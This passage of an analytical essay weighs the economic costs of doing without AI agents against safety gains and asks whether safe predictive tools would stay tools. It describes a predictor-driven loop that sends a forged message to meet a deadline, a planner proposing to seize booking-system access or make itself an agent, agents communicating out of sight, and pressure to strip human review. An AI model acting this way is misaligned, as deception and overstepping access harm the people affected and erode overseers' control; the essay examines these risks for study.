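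If research on AI works the same way, the present gap between tools and agents partly reflects where companies have spent their money. Shifting research toward tools would narrow the gap, and would be cheaper now than after another ten years of work on agents. But the shift helps only if the elasticity is high enough.

### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, simulates the cost of doing without agents from 2025 to 2045. In its "Tool World", AI only assists people. In its "Agent World", agents can do any job at least as well as a person and can make more agents. Sytsma intends the two worlds as the extremes of what is possible.

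In slightly simplified notation, their output is:

- **Tool World:** *Y* = *K*^*α* × (*ZL*)^(1−*α*)
- **Agent World:** *Y* = *K*^*α* × [*Z*(*L* + *ωN*)]^(1−*α*)

*K* is capital such as buildings and machines, *L* is the number of human workers, *Z* is the level of technology, and *α* is 0.35. *N* is the number of agents, each of which does the work of *ω* people. At this value of *α*, doubling the workforce raises output by 57% with *K* and *Z* unchanged. Buying computers can double the workforce in Agent World, whereas in Tool World the workforce grows only when the population does.

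The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware, which gets 15% cheaper each year until its price has fallen by 99%. After a "takeoff" year, agents also help increase their own number, so it grows faster as hardware gets cheaper.

Technology improves through research. Each year *Z* increases by *λRZ*^0.45, where *R* is research effort and *λ* is a constant that makes technology grow by 0.9% in the first year. The growth *rate* is therefore *λR*/*Z*^0.55, which falls as technology advances unless research effort keeps rising. In other words, ideas get harder to find. If *H* is the number of human researchers and *M* the number of agents doing research, then:

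- **Tool World:** *R* = (1 + *ψ*_tool) × *H*
- **Agent World:** *R* = *H* + *ψ*_agent × *M*

Nobody knows most of the numbers in these equations, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 1,000 simulations. He also graded the evidence for each range.

| Quantity | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in a researcher's output from tools (*ψ*_tool) | 10% to 90% | Limited |
| Share of GDP spent on computing hardware each year | 0.3% to 10% | Limited |
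| Ordinary work done by one agent, in human workers (*ω*) | 1 to 10 | None, highly speculative |
| Research done by one agent, in human researchers (*ψ*_agent) | 1 to 20 | None, highly speculative |
| Full-time agents that one unit of computing hardware can run | 0.00001 to 0.01 | None, highly speculative |
| Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| Response of agent numbers to cheaper hardware (an elasticity) | 0.1 to 1 | Pure speculation |
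| Change in the exponent 0.45 as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

Agent World grew much faster on average:

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

By 2045, Agent World's output averaged 3.55 times Tool World's. In 2% of the runs it was slightly smaller than Tool World's, because the agents were inefficient and too few.

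That average doesn't describe a typical run well. Over 20 years, an economy that grows at the median rate of 4.6% ends up 2.46 times its original size, and one that grows at 2.0% ends up 1.49 times its original size, so the first is only about 1.65 times as large as the second. The average is so much higher because Agent World's output became orders of magnitude larger in a few runs. If nine runs out of ten ended with a ratio of 1.65, the tenth would need a ratio of nearly 21 to bring the average up to 3.55.

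A ratio of 1.65 still means a big loss. If Tool World kept growing at 2.0% a year, it would reach the typical Agent World's 2045 output in about 2070.

The results depend most on how many agents a unit of hardware can run, which Sytsma can estimate only to within a factor of 1,000. Changing the exponent in the research equation by just 0.01 can also shift the growth gap by nearly a percentage point.

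If the model is right, allowing only a few closely watched agents in research would also give up almost as much growth as banning them. In the model, agents barely raise growth when they make up less than a quarter of researchers, but when they make up at least 90%, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045.

### How much safety would have to be worth

Sytsma then calculated how large the benefits missing from his model, such as safety, would have to be to make Tool World the better choice. For each world, he calculated a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a planner would value as highly as that world's uncertain future. The missing benefits would have to make up the difference between the two amounts.

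The loss from doing without agents is 2.8 times one year's GDP for a planner who hardly minds risk, 2.2 times for a moderately cautious one, and 1.2 times for a very cautious one. Caution lowers the figure because much of Agent World's average advantage comes from rare runs with enormous growth, which a cautious planner gives little weight.

These figures may be too low for anyone who cares much about the future. The calculation discounts future output by 8% a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only 21 cents. It also stops in 2045. If the growth gap continues after that, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

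Economists compare a loss of GDP with a risk of death by putting a dollar value on a life. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers use a value of around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Losing 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP, RAND's range, is therefore about as bad as a 1% to 3% risk of death. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

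So by ordinary American standards, doing without agents through 2045 would be worthwhile if it reduced everyone's chance of dying by more than about 3 percentage points. A reduction of one in 10,000 would be far too small to justify it. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the danger the substitute removes. If tools left half of the danger in place, the original danger would have to be twice as large to justify the same sacrifice as if they removed all of it.

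### What the estimate assumes

RAND's model assumes that someone has solved alignment, so that agents always work for people's benefit. The growth gap therefore shows how much growth we would lose by giving up safe agents, which would need no substitute. Adding a chance of failure to the output figures doesn't fix this. With a 10% chance of losing everything, the typical Agent World's expected output would still be about 1.49 times Tool World's. Expected output makes the gamble look good because it leaves out the value people place on being alive.

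The model also assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for human workers, with an infinite elasticity of substitution, because Agent World's equation adds agents to people. If people and agents instead combine like the tools and agents in the company's formula, the elasticity matters a great deal. With one unit of people and 100 units of agents, output is 50.5 if they are perfect substitutes, but only about 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, because the work that needs people limits total output.

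Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower without agents, and cites studies in which then-current AI complements human labor. Agents have since taken over far more of the work in software and mathematics than the systems in those studies could. But medical trials still depend on patients who take months to get better.

I find the limit on tools the hardest assumption to accept. With a 90% increase in output, a researcher does in 53 hours what used to take 100, so tools save at most 47% of her time. Sytsma based the range on estimates that existing AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60%. But in each run he keeps the boost constant for 20 years, which assumes the tools never improve, while the number of agents grows and each may do the work of up to 20 researchers.

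In addition, tools in the model help only researchers. A nurse or an engineer benefits from them only when research raises the general level of technology. This is why AI adds just 3% to Tool World's output by 2045, and why the gap between the worlds is nearly the whole value of AI. Tool World also contains only narrow systems, so it excludes superhuman predictors like Scientist AI, the kind of system that many people who want a substitute for agents are hoping for.

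A rough calculation from the study's equations, with capital held the same, suggests that tools would have to make researchers about six times as productive from the start to match the typical Agent World in 2045. That means saving about five-sixths of a researcher's time. AlphaFold saved more than that on one step of biological research, but no tool has come close for research as a whole.

All three assumptions make agents look better relative to tools. The simulation also leaves out political resistance, mass unemployment and limits on energy. Its result is therefore best read as a high estimate of the loss through 2045, as Sytsma presents it. The loss could still be larger if agents made research more efficient in ways the model excludes.

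### The case for waiting

Aguirre expects the loss to be small. In his chapter for Keep The Future Human, he argues that people have barely begun to use the AI systems they already have, and that many of the most capable ones are narrow. He thinks medicine already has plenty of talented biologists and chemists, who would make enormous progress with powerful tools. He admits that cures would arrive later without more general AI and calls this "a real cost".

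Aguirre is assuming that other AI systems could replace agents with little loss, which in economic terms is a high elasticity of substitution. The protein and hurricane models support him, but he doesn't estimate how much later the cures would come without agents.

His better argument is that waiting keeps options open. A society that waits can still build powerful agents once it knows how to make them safe, and nearly everyone will still get the benefits, but if it hurries and loses control, it can't go back. Suppose that building agents now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that 20 years of safety research would reduce it to 1%. Waiting those 20 years would then avoid nine percentage points of risk.

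A pause is worth much less if nobody learns to make agents safer during it, because the risk will be the same when it ends. People also have to be able to end the pause when the time comes, and to prevent others from ignoring it until then.

Sytsma also estimated the cost of shorter delays. In the median run, bringing the takeoff forward by a year is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, with a range of 20% to 380% in all but the most extreme runs. He infers that a two-year delay would cost a very cautious planner as much as giving up agents until 2045. That estimate seems too high, because the calculation compares each year's output with the next year's in the same run and so includes growth that would have happened without agents.

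### The lives that delay would cost

People who oppose waiting argue that some of the losses it causes are permanent, because a cure found in 2045 can't help a patient who died in 2035.

In a country of 100 million people where 1% of the population dies each year, treatments that halved the death rate would save 500,000 lives a year, or 0.5% of the population. If agents would lead to such treatments and every life counts equally, delaying agents by a year is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than half a percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by more than five points.

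This comparison overstates the loss from waiting, because most of the people who die during the delay would be old, while a catastrophe would also kill children with most of their lives ahead of them. It could understate the loss if the treatments extended life enormously. Bostrom (2026) builds on that possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for aging, which would otherwise be fatal.

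Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds, who would live for about 1,400 years on average at their present death rate. Someone with 40 years left would then increase their life expectancy by taking a gamble with even a 97% chance of death, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Bostrom doesn't recommend such a gamble, and his later models allow for progress in safety and for extra years being worth less than earlier ones. He still concludes that high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many settings of the models, he favors developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

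His conclusion depends heavily on considering only the interests of people alive now. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he set aside the impersonal view, which aims to minimize the risk of extinction, but that it would also matter to an overall judgment. Anyone who cares about future generations has far more to lose from extinction and less to lose from a delay.

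In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances. At 58, he has more to gain from new treatments than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

The delay argument also compares having superintelligence with not having it. With a substitute, only the extra delay counts as a loss. If agents would produce a cure in 10 years and scientists with good tools would produce it in 15, doing without agents would mean five more years of deaths from that disease, not the loss of the cure's whole benefit.

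### Wealth, risk and longer lives

How much risk people should accept also depends on what they would gain by taking it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He stresses that he made up the risk figure.

In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Jones shows that people should keep using the AI as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the risk (10%/1%, or 10). As people become richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises, and they should stop using the AI once it reaches 10.

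The ratio rises faster for people who are more averse to risk. Economists describe risk aversion with a number, *γ*. At *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
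| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, the growth rate is only 5 times the risk. That is below 6, so people should never start, whatever their risk aversion.

Jones also considers an AI that poses a single risk of extinction when people first use it, and calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth at once |
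|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the last column, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% at *γ* = 2. At this level of risk aversion, the well-being from consumption *c* is 7 − 1/*c*. If today's consumption is 1, well-being is 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. Someone whose consumption would otherwise stay the same should accept a one-in-seven chance of death (about 14%) for that gain. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would gradually bring part of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

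Longer life doesn't lose its value in this way. Cutting the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Once future years are discounted, that makes a person's remaining life worth about a third more, which is enough by itself to justify a 25% risk of extinction. Jones notes that longer lives and the risk of extinction are in the same units.

Caring more about the future strengthens both effects. With infinite wealth, *γ* = 2 and much less discounting, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend life, but rises from 30% to 91% if it halves the death rate. The second result depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and for them the acceptable risk would be lower.

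His model leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI, though he notes that waiting may be the best choice. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online extension of the model, adds the option to pause. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code, and the results now favor a pause in some cases.

Jones compares AI with no AI, but his formula also works for a choice between tools and agents. Suppose that tools carry no risk of extinction and leave growth at 2%, as in RAND's Tool World, while agents raise growth to 10% and halve the death rate. The highest risk worth taking to get agents then depends on how much of the fall in the death rate tools could deliver without them:

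| Share of the fall that tools deliver | Highest acceptable risk at *γ* = 2 | Highest acceptable risk at *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 27% |
| Half | 18% | 16% |
| All | 4% | 2% |

If scientists with tools could find the same treatments just as quickly, agents would offer only faster growth in consumption, and a cautious person would accept very little risk for that. But if finding the treatments requires agents, a large gamble can be rational even for someone who cares little about getting richer.

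The evidence so far puts medicine nearer the bottom of the table, because slow laboratory tests limit what agents can add. But an agent that ran thousands of experiments in parallel, or tried treatments no scientist would have thought of, could move medicine toward the top. Nobody has yet measured how many years of medical progress that would save.

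## Would a safe substitute remove the danger once in use?

Even if AI tools could do nearly everything agents can, at a price people will pay, putting a good one on sale would not remove all the danger. A solar panel settles most of the safety question because nobody can make it burn coal. But an AI tool is software, so anyone who has it can connect it to other programs, or drop it for an agent that works faster. Some of AI's dangers also don't depend on agents.

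### How a predictor becomes an agent

A short program, like the "master program" that Tallinn described, can turn a predictor into an agent with this loop:

1. Write down the goal and everything that has happened so far.
2. Ask the predictor, for each available action, how likely the goal is if the program takes that action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record and go back to step 2.

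Suppose an office uses this loop to get a delivery by Friday. The predictor estimates a 60% chance of success if the program emails the supplier, 85% if it also orders from a second supplier, and 95% if it sends the supplier's warehouse a message forged in the name of the supplier's director. All three estimates may be unbiased. The predictor has no goal involving the delivery, and nobody wrote deception into the program. The program still sends the forged message, because it takes whatever action scores highest.

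The loop is even simpler with a language model, because the program can prompt the model for the next step in words, and the model has already learned to write like people who have goals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern admits to thinking that the danger of agent-like behavior in tools was mostly theoretical until seeing how well GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, could imitate agents.

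Programmers first used such models mainly to complete the code they were typing. Coding agents came into wide use in the first half of 2025, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 projects on GitHub. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes the same shift among Claude users. A year earlier, most used it for conversation, but they now increasingly give it long tasks to carry out as an agent.

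Anthropic's data also suggest that much of the difference comes from the software around the model. The typical conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in the company's chat and office products, while the typical session that produces one in Claude Code, its coding agent, contains a single human prompt. Anthropic rated how much each session left to Claude's judgment on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. Most of the gap remained when the company compared sessions that ran on the same model. A developer who releases a model to give advice therefore can't count on it being used only for that.

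Conversion can also happen without anyone writing a loop. Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool was Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to the driver. Gwern suspects that Google constantly tests variations on its users and keeps the ones that increase use. If so, the company and the program together select routes and displays for their effect on people, even though the program only shows a map. YouTube openly switched from predicting which video a viewer would watch next to reinforcement learning that took later effects into account. The lead developer called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state".

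### A plan that calls for an agent

Armstrong expects that a capable planning AI would propose turning itself into an agent. He argues in *Tools want to become agents* that the best plan for reaching a goal makes the best use of everything the user controls, including the AI itself. The more capable the AI is, the better the plan "turn me into an agent with this goal" becomes.

The health ministry's plan to find and treat patients included 40,000 clinic visits. If civil servants need six weeks to arrange them, but the planner could do it in a day with access to the clinics' booking system, a planner that ranks plans by lives saved will put the plan that gives it access at the top. The plan need not mention an agent. It might copy the planner's software into another system, or have officials consult the planner constantly and always follow its recommendations.

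In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop wouldn't create an agent with a lasting goal, because that agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits the tool but not the contents of the plan. Another reader pointed out that hammers, digital watches and compilers have never turned into agents, but none of these makes plans. Armstrong granted that he could show the effect only in a toy example and that working out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer.

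His argument requires only that plans be ranked by cost and speed, so it is less strange than the word "want" in his title makes it sound. The ministry can refuse the planner access to the booking system, but granting access might be a good idea, and so might the next small extension. A third commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent one sensible step at a time. The companies that built coding agents took those steps without any AI suggesting them.

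### Is an agent with an honest core easier to control?

Conversion would matter less if the resulting agents were safe, and an agent built around an honest predictor could be much easier to control than one trained for results from start to finish. The office could add a line to its program that also asks the predictor how likely the supplier would be to object on learning of each action. The program could then drop every action that scores above 5%. The forged message would score near 100%, so the program would order from the second supplier instead. The goal, the limit and the record of what happened are all in plain text, where an auditor can read and change them.

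This advantage is the best reason to build honest predictors even if they all end up inside agents. LawZero's safety argument doesn't yet cover such agents, however, and the advantage has other limits. Whoever runs the program can delete the line, which in the office's case raises the chance of a delivery from 85% to 95%. Developers might also start to train the predictor on which of its answers led to deliveries, and that training would reward it for influencing the result.

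A good predictor would also help agents that other people had built badly. People who already plan well would gain a little from a tool that forecasts slightly better than they do, but an agent that pursues its goals persistently and is poor at judging which plans will work would gain far more, because the tool would supply the judgment it lacks. Excellent tools might therefore make dangerous agents more capable from the day they appear, unless the tools' operators can recognize such agents and refuse to serve them.

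### What removing the human is worth

Even if nobody converts the tools, buyers may simply prefer agents. Gwern thinks they will, partly because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If people take up a share *h* of the time, and AI becomes *s* times faster at everything else, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast.

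| Share of time that people take | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the speed of decisions, and a rival without an overseer will win the trade.

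Companies gain more from removing human review as AI improves. If a job takes 100 minutes and half of that is review, dropping the review makes the job twice as fast. Once AI can do the other half in 5 minutes, dropping the review cuts the total from 55 minutes to 5, which is 11 times as fast. A company might accept a worse AI for that speed. If one unreviewed job in five failed and the company had to repeat it, the work would still go almost nine times as fast.

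Human reviewers may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program suggested moves and people picked among them. From around 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Gwern adds that people mostly want results anyway. A driver, for example, wants directions only as a way to reach her destination.

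Amdahl's law is less powerful than it looks, because it concerns the time a single job takes. A bank that wants to decide more loan applications can hire more reviewers and work on many applications at once, though it has to pay them. Human review also adds very little time where another step is slow, as laboratory tests are in drug discovery. The pressure to remove human review should therefore be strong in trading, warfare and software, but weak in much of medicine.

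Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual circumstances, and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the move to agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

### How much people delegate

Software fits the prediction closely. *Agentic Much?* estimated that 22% to 29% of the GitHub projects it examined had adopted coding agents, which were only months old at the time. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, repeated the analysis on 12,794 projects started after August 2025 and found agents in 72% to 76% of them, compared with 26% to 33% of older projects. Many of the new projects were about AI agents, so the sample probably overstates how common agents are in programming generally.

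Users also supervise agents differently as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they are still paying attention but have moved from approving every step to watching for problems.

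Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 73% of its actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. That share was 87% on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise Claude least on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to foresee. These figures rely on Claude's own classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see every check its customers had in place.

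Outside software, adoption is slower and less even. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a McKinsey survey from August 2026, found that 40% of large companies were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Among customers who use the AI in Domo, a data-analysis platform, about 90% have agents explore and look up data, which is close to using a tool, and only about 5% let them run workflows automatically, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *企業導入AI Agent真實現況曝光 僅5%放手自動化工作流程* (2026).

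Some companies have become more cautious. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies with autonomous agents whether they let the agents change live systems after only automatic checks, or planned to within a year. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports that the share answering yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. The two months' respondents were separate groups of volunteers, with only 140 people in August, so the true change may be smaller. But they had good reason for caution, since 61% of those whose companies test AI before release had seen an agent or another AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

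Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) also found a slight increase in collaborative use, in which Claude works with a person rather than taking over the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work situations and found that they tended to favor AI that does much of the work while people keep oversight or the final decision. But these preferences may not last. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and its regular users often turn that off.

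The data support Gwern's claim about the direction of the pressure, but not his claim that it is irresistible. They also come mostly from work where mistakes are easy to correct. Software accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's business data, and only 0.8% of all the actions looked irreversible. We can't infer from this how quickly people would hand over irreversible decisions.

### Where the law keeps people in charge

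Radiology has had good AI tools for years. US regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for it, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, and a few products can work without a doctor reading the image. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology.

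Liability is part of the explanation. AJMC (2026), a US health-care journal, says current malpractice law holds physicians responsible whether or not they used AI. A radiologist told Medical Brief that a licensed physician also has to approve an AI's findings. Dark Daily, a newsletter for medical laboratories, quotes a malpractice policy that covers only readings a licensed physician has reviewed. A hospital that removed its radiologists would save their salaries but might have to pay for every mistake without insurance.

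But governments can waive such rules. In January 2026, Utah let a chatbot called Doctronic renew prescriptions, a task that state and federal laws reserve for licensed professionals. Utah used a "regulatory sandbox", a program that lets state officials suspend laws for promising AI companies. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah to stop, citing side effects and drug interactions. Texas and Wyoming were also waiving rules for AI.

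European lawmakers have delayed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties for systems covered from December 2027, including human oversight, haven't changed.

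So law can keep the pressure Gwern describes in check for a long time, particularly if patients can sue the person who signs. It works less well when a state wants to attract AI companies, and it would do little in high-frequency trading or war, where a competitor may be in another country.

### Ninety fewer agents out of a hundred

Suppose that tools win most of the market anyway, and replace 90 out of every 100 agents. If those were coal plants of equal size, their emissions would fall by 90%. The effect on the risk from agents depends on how dangerous each one is. If each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

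1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of agents | Total risk if each carries 5% | Total risk if each carries 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

When each agent carries a 0.1% risk, substitution works almost as it does for coal, and removing 90% of the agents removes about 90% of the risk. When each carries a 5% risk, the first 50 replacements out of 100 barely reduce the total risk, because at least one of the remaining 50 agents will almost certainly cause a disaster. The last ten replacements reduce the total by 40 percentage points. A partial substitute is most useful where individual agents are already fairly safe, so replacing agents with tools and making agents safer complement each other.

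The table assumes that the agents are equally dangerous, but tools will tend to replace the agents that do the simplest work. If 90 of the 100 agents are simple, with a 0.1% risk each, and the other ten are very capable, with a 5% risk each, the total risk is 45%. Replacing all 90 simple agents reduces it only to 40%.

It also assumes that the agents' risks are independent, which is false when they run on the same model. If there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy dangerous, the total risk is 5% whether there are 100 copies or one, so replacing 99 of them would not reduce it. The risks are also not independent when agents can influence one another, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 after they found a way to communicate, or when one attacker can take over many agents at once.

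A shared flaw can also make partial substitution more valuable. If a catastrophe required at least 50 copies to act together, because a smaller group couldn't overcome human resistance, then cutting their number to ten would remove the danger. But if a single agent could do irreversible harm, substitution would have to reach nearly every capable agent, including those run by military forces and by companies in countries that hadn't agreed to the policy.

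### Dangers that need no agent

A world without AI agents would still have people with bad intentions. In his chapter for Keep The Future Human, Aguirre points out that a rich criminal could already try to hire chemists to design a new weapon, but would have trouble finding a team willing to do it. A capable AI tool could supply the same expertise to many more people, who wouldn't need to find willing chemists.

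Specialized biology models are a good example because, unlike agents, they have no goals and take no actions. A model that has learned from the genes and proteins of many organisms might predict how a change in a virus would affect its behavior. Vaccine developers could use that prediction to prepare for new variants, but someone else could use it to make a disease worse. Under Aguirre's rules, the model would count as strong in only one of his three properties, intelligence, so its developers wouldn't need permission to train it.

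To turn a prediction into a weapon, the user would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. An agent that could plan the project and order supplies would probably help more than a predictor, so removing agents should reduce this danger somewhat. But a predictor's lack of goals does not protect against misuse, because the user supplies the goal. The argument for Scientist AI does not cover misuse for the same reason.

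Developers can have a tool refuse dangerous questions. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that an oracle might decline to answer if it predicts the answer would lead to catastrophe, much as Scientist AI's guardrail would. Such refusals work only while the developer controls access to the tool. Aguirre notes that once a company releases a model for anyone to download and modify, users can usually remove its safety measures. He wants strict limits on which models companies may release this way.

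Replacing AI agents with tools also doesn't remove the danger of persuasion. A political campaign could ask an honest predictor how likely each of 1,000 messages is to change a particular voter's mind, then send the one with the highest probability. Every probability the predictor reported would be true. Aguirre expects companies to use AI to produce material that a particular person will find hard to stop watching, and then to learn from that person's reactions. He also expects AI assistants to replace search engines and social media feeds as the place where companies try to influence their customers.

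People can come to rely too much on AI without anyone having bad intentions. Gwern compares the people who oversee capable AI to drivers who follow satellite directions until they can no longer find their own way. People are also poor judges of answers outside their knowledge. Gwern mentions that the people OpenAI paid to rate its models' answers were easily fooled by fluent mistakes. If users lose the skills they need to check a tool, leaving the decisions to them gives less protection each year.

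Good advice can do harm when everyone takes it, as traffic shows. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 45 + 20, or 65 minutes. Then a navigation app finds a shortcut that links the two narrow roads and takes no time. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, even with every car on it, so the app correctly tells each driver to use both. When all 4,000 follow this advice, each spends 40 + 40, or 80 minutes, and no single driver can save time by ignoring the app. This is Braess's paradox, and Gwern writes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse navigation apps of causing it.

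The last danger grows as the tool's answers become more accurate. An oracle would give its operator great power, as Bostrom warned, perhaps enough to put that operator beyond anyone's control. A government with an excellent predictor could ask which of its opponents were likely to organize a protest, or which generals would support a coup. Solar power poses no closely equivalent danger, since owning many solar panels doesn't help anyone outwit a rival.

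Letting everyone have the tool, the obvious remedy, would also give biology models to people who might misuse them. Aguirre calls this an acute tension. He also doubts that free models would spread power much, since three companies still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He prefers public or nonprofit developers, public ownership of large stakes in AI companies, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. The companies that control the leading models would have strong reasons to resist these changes.
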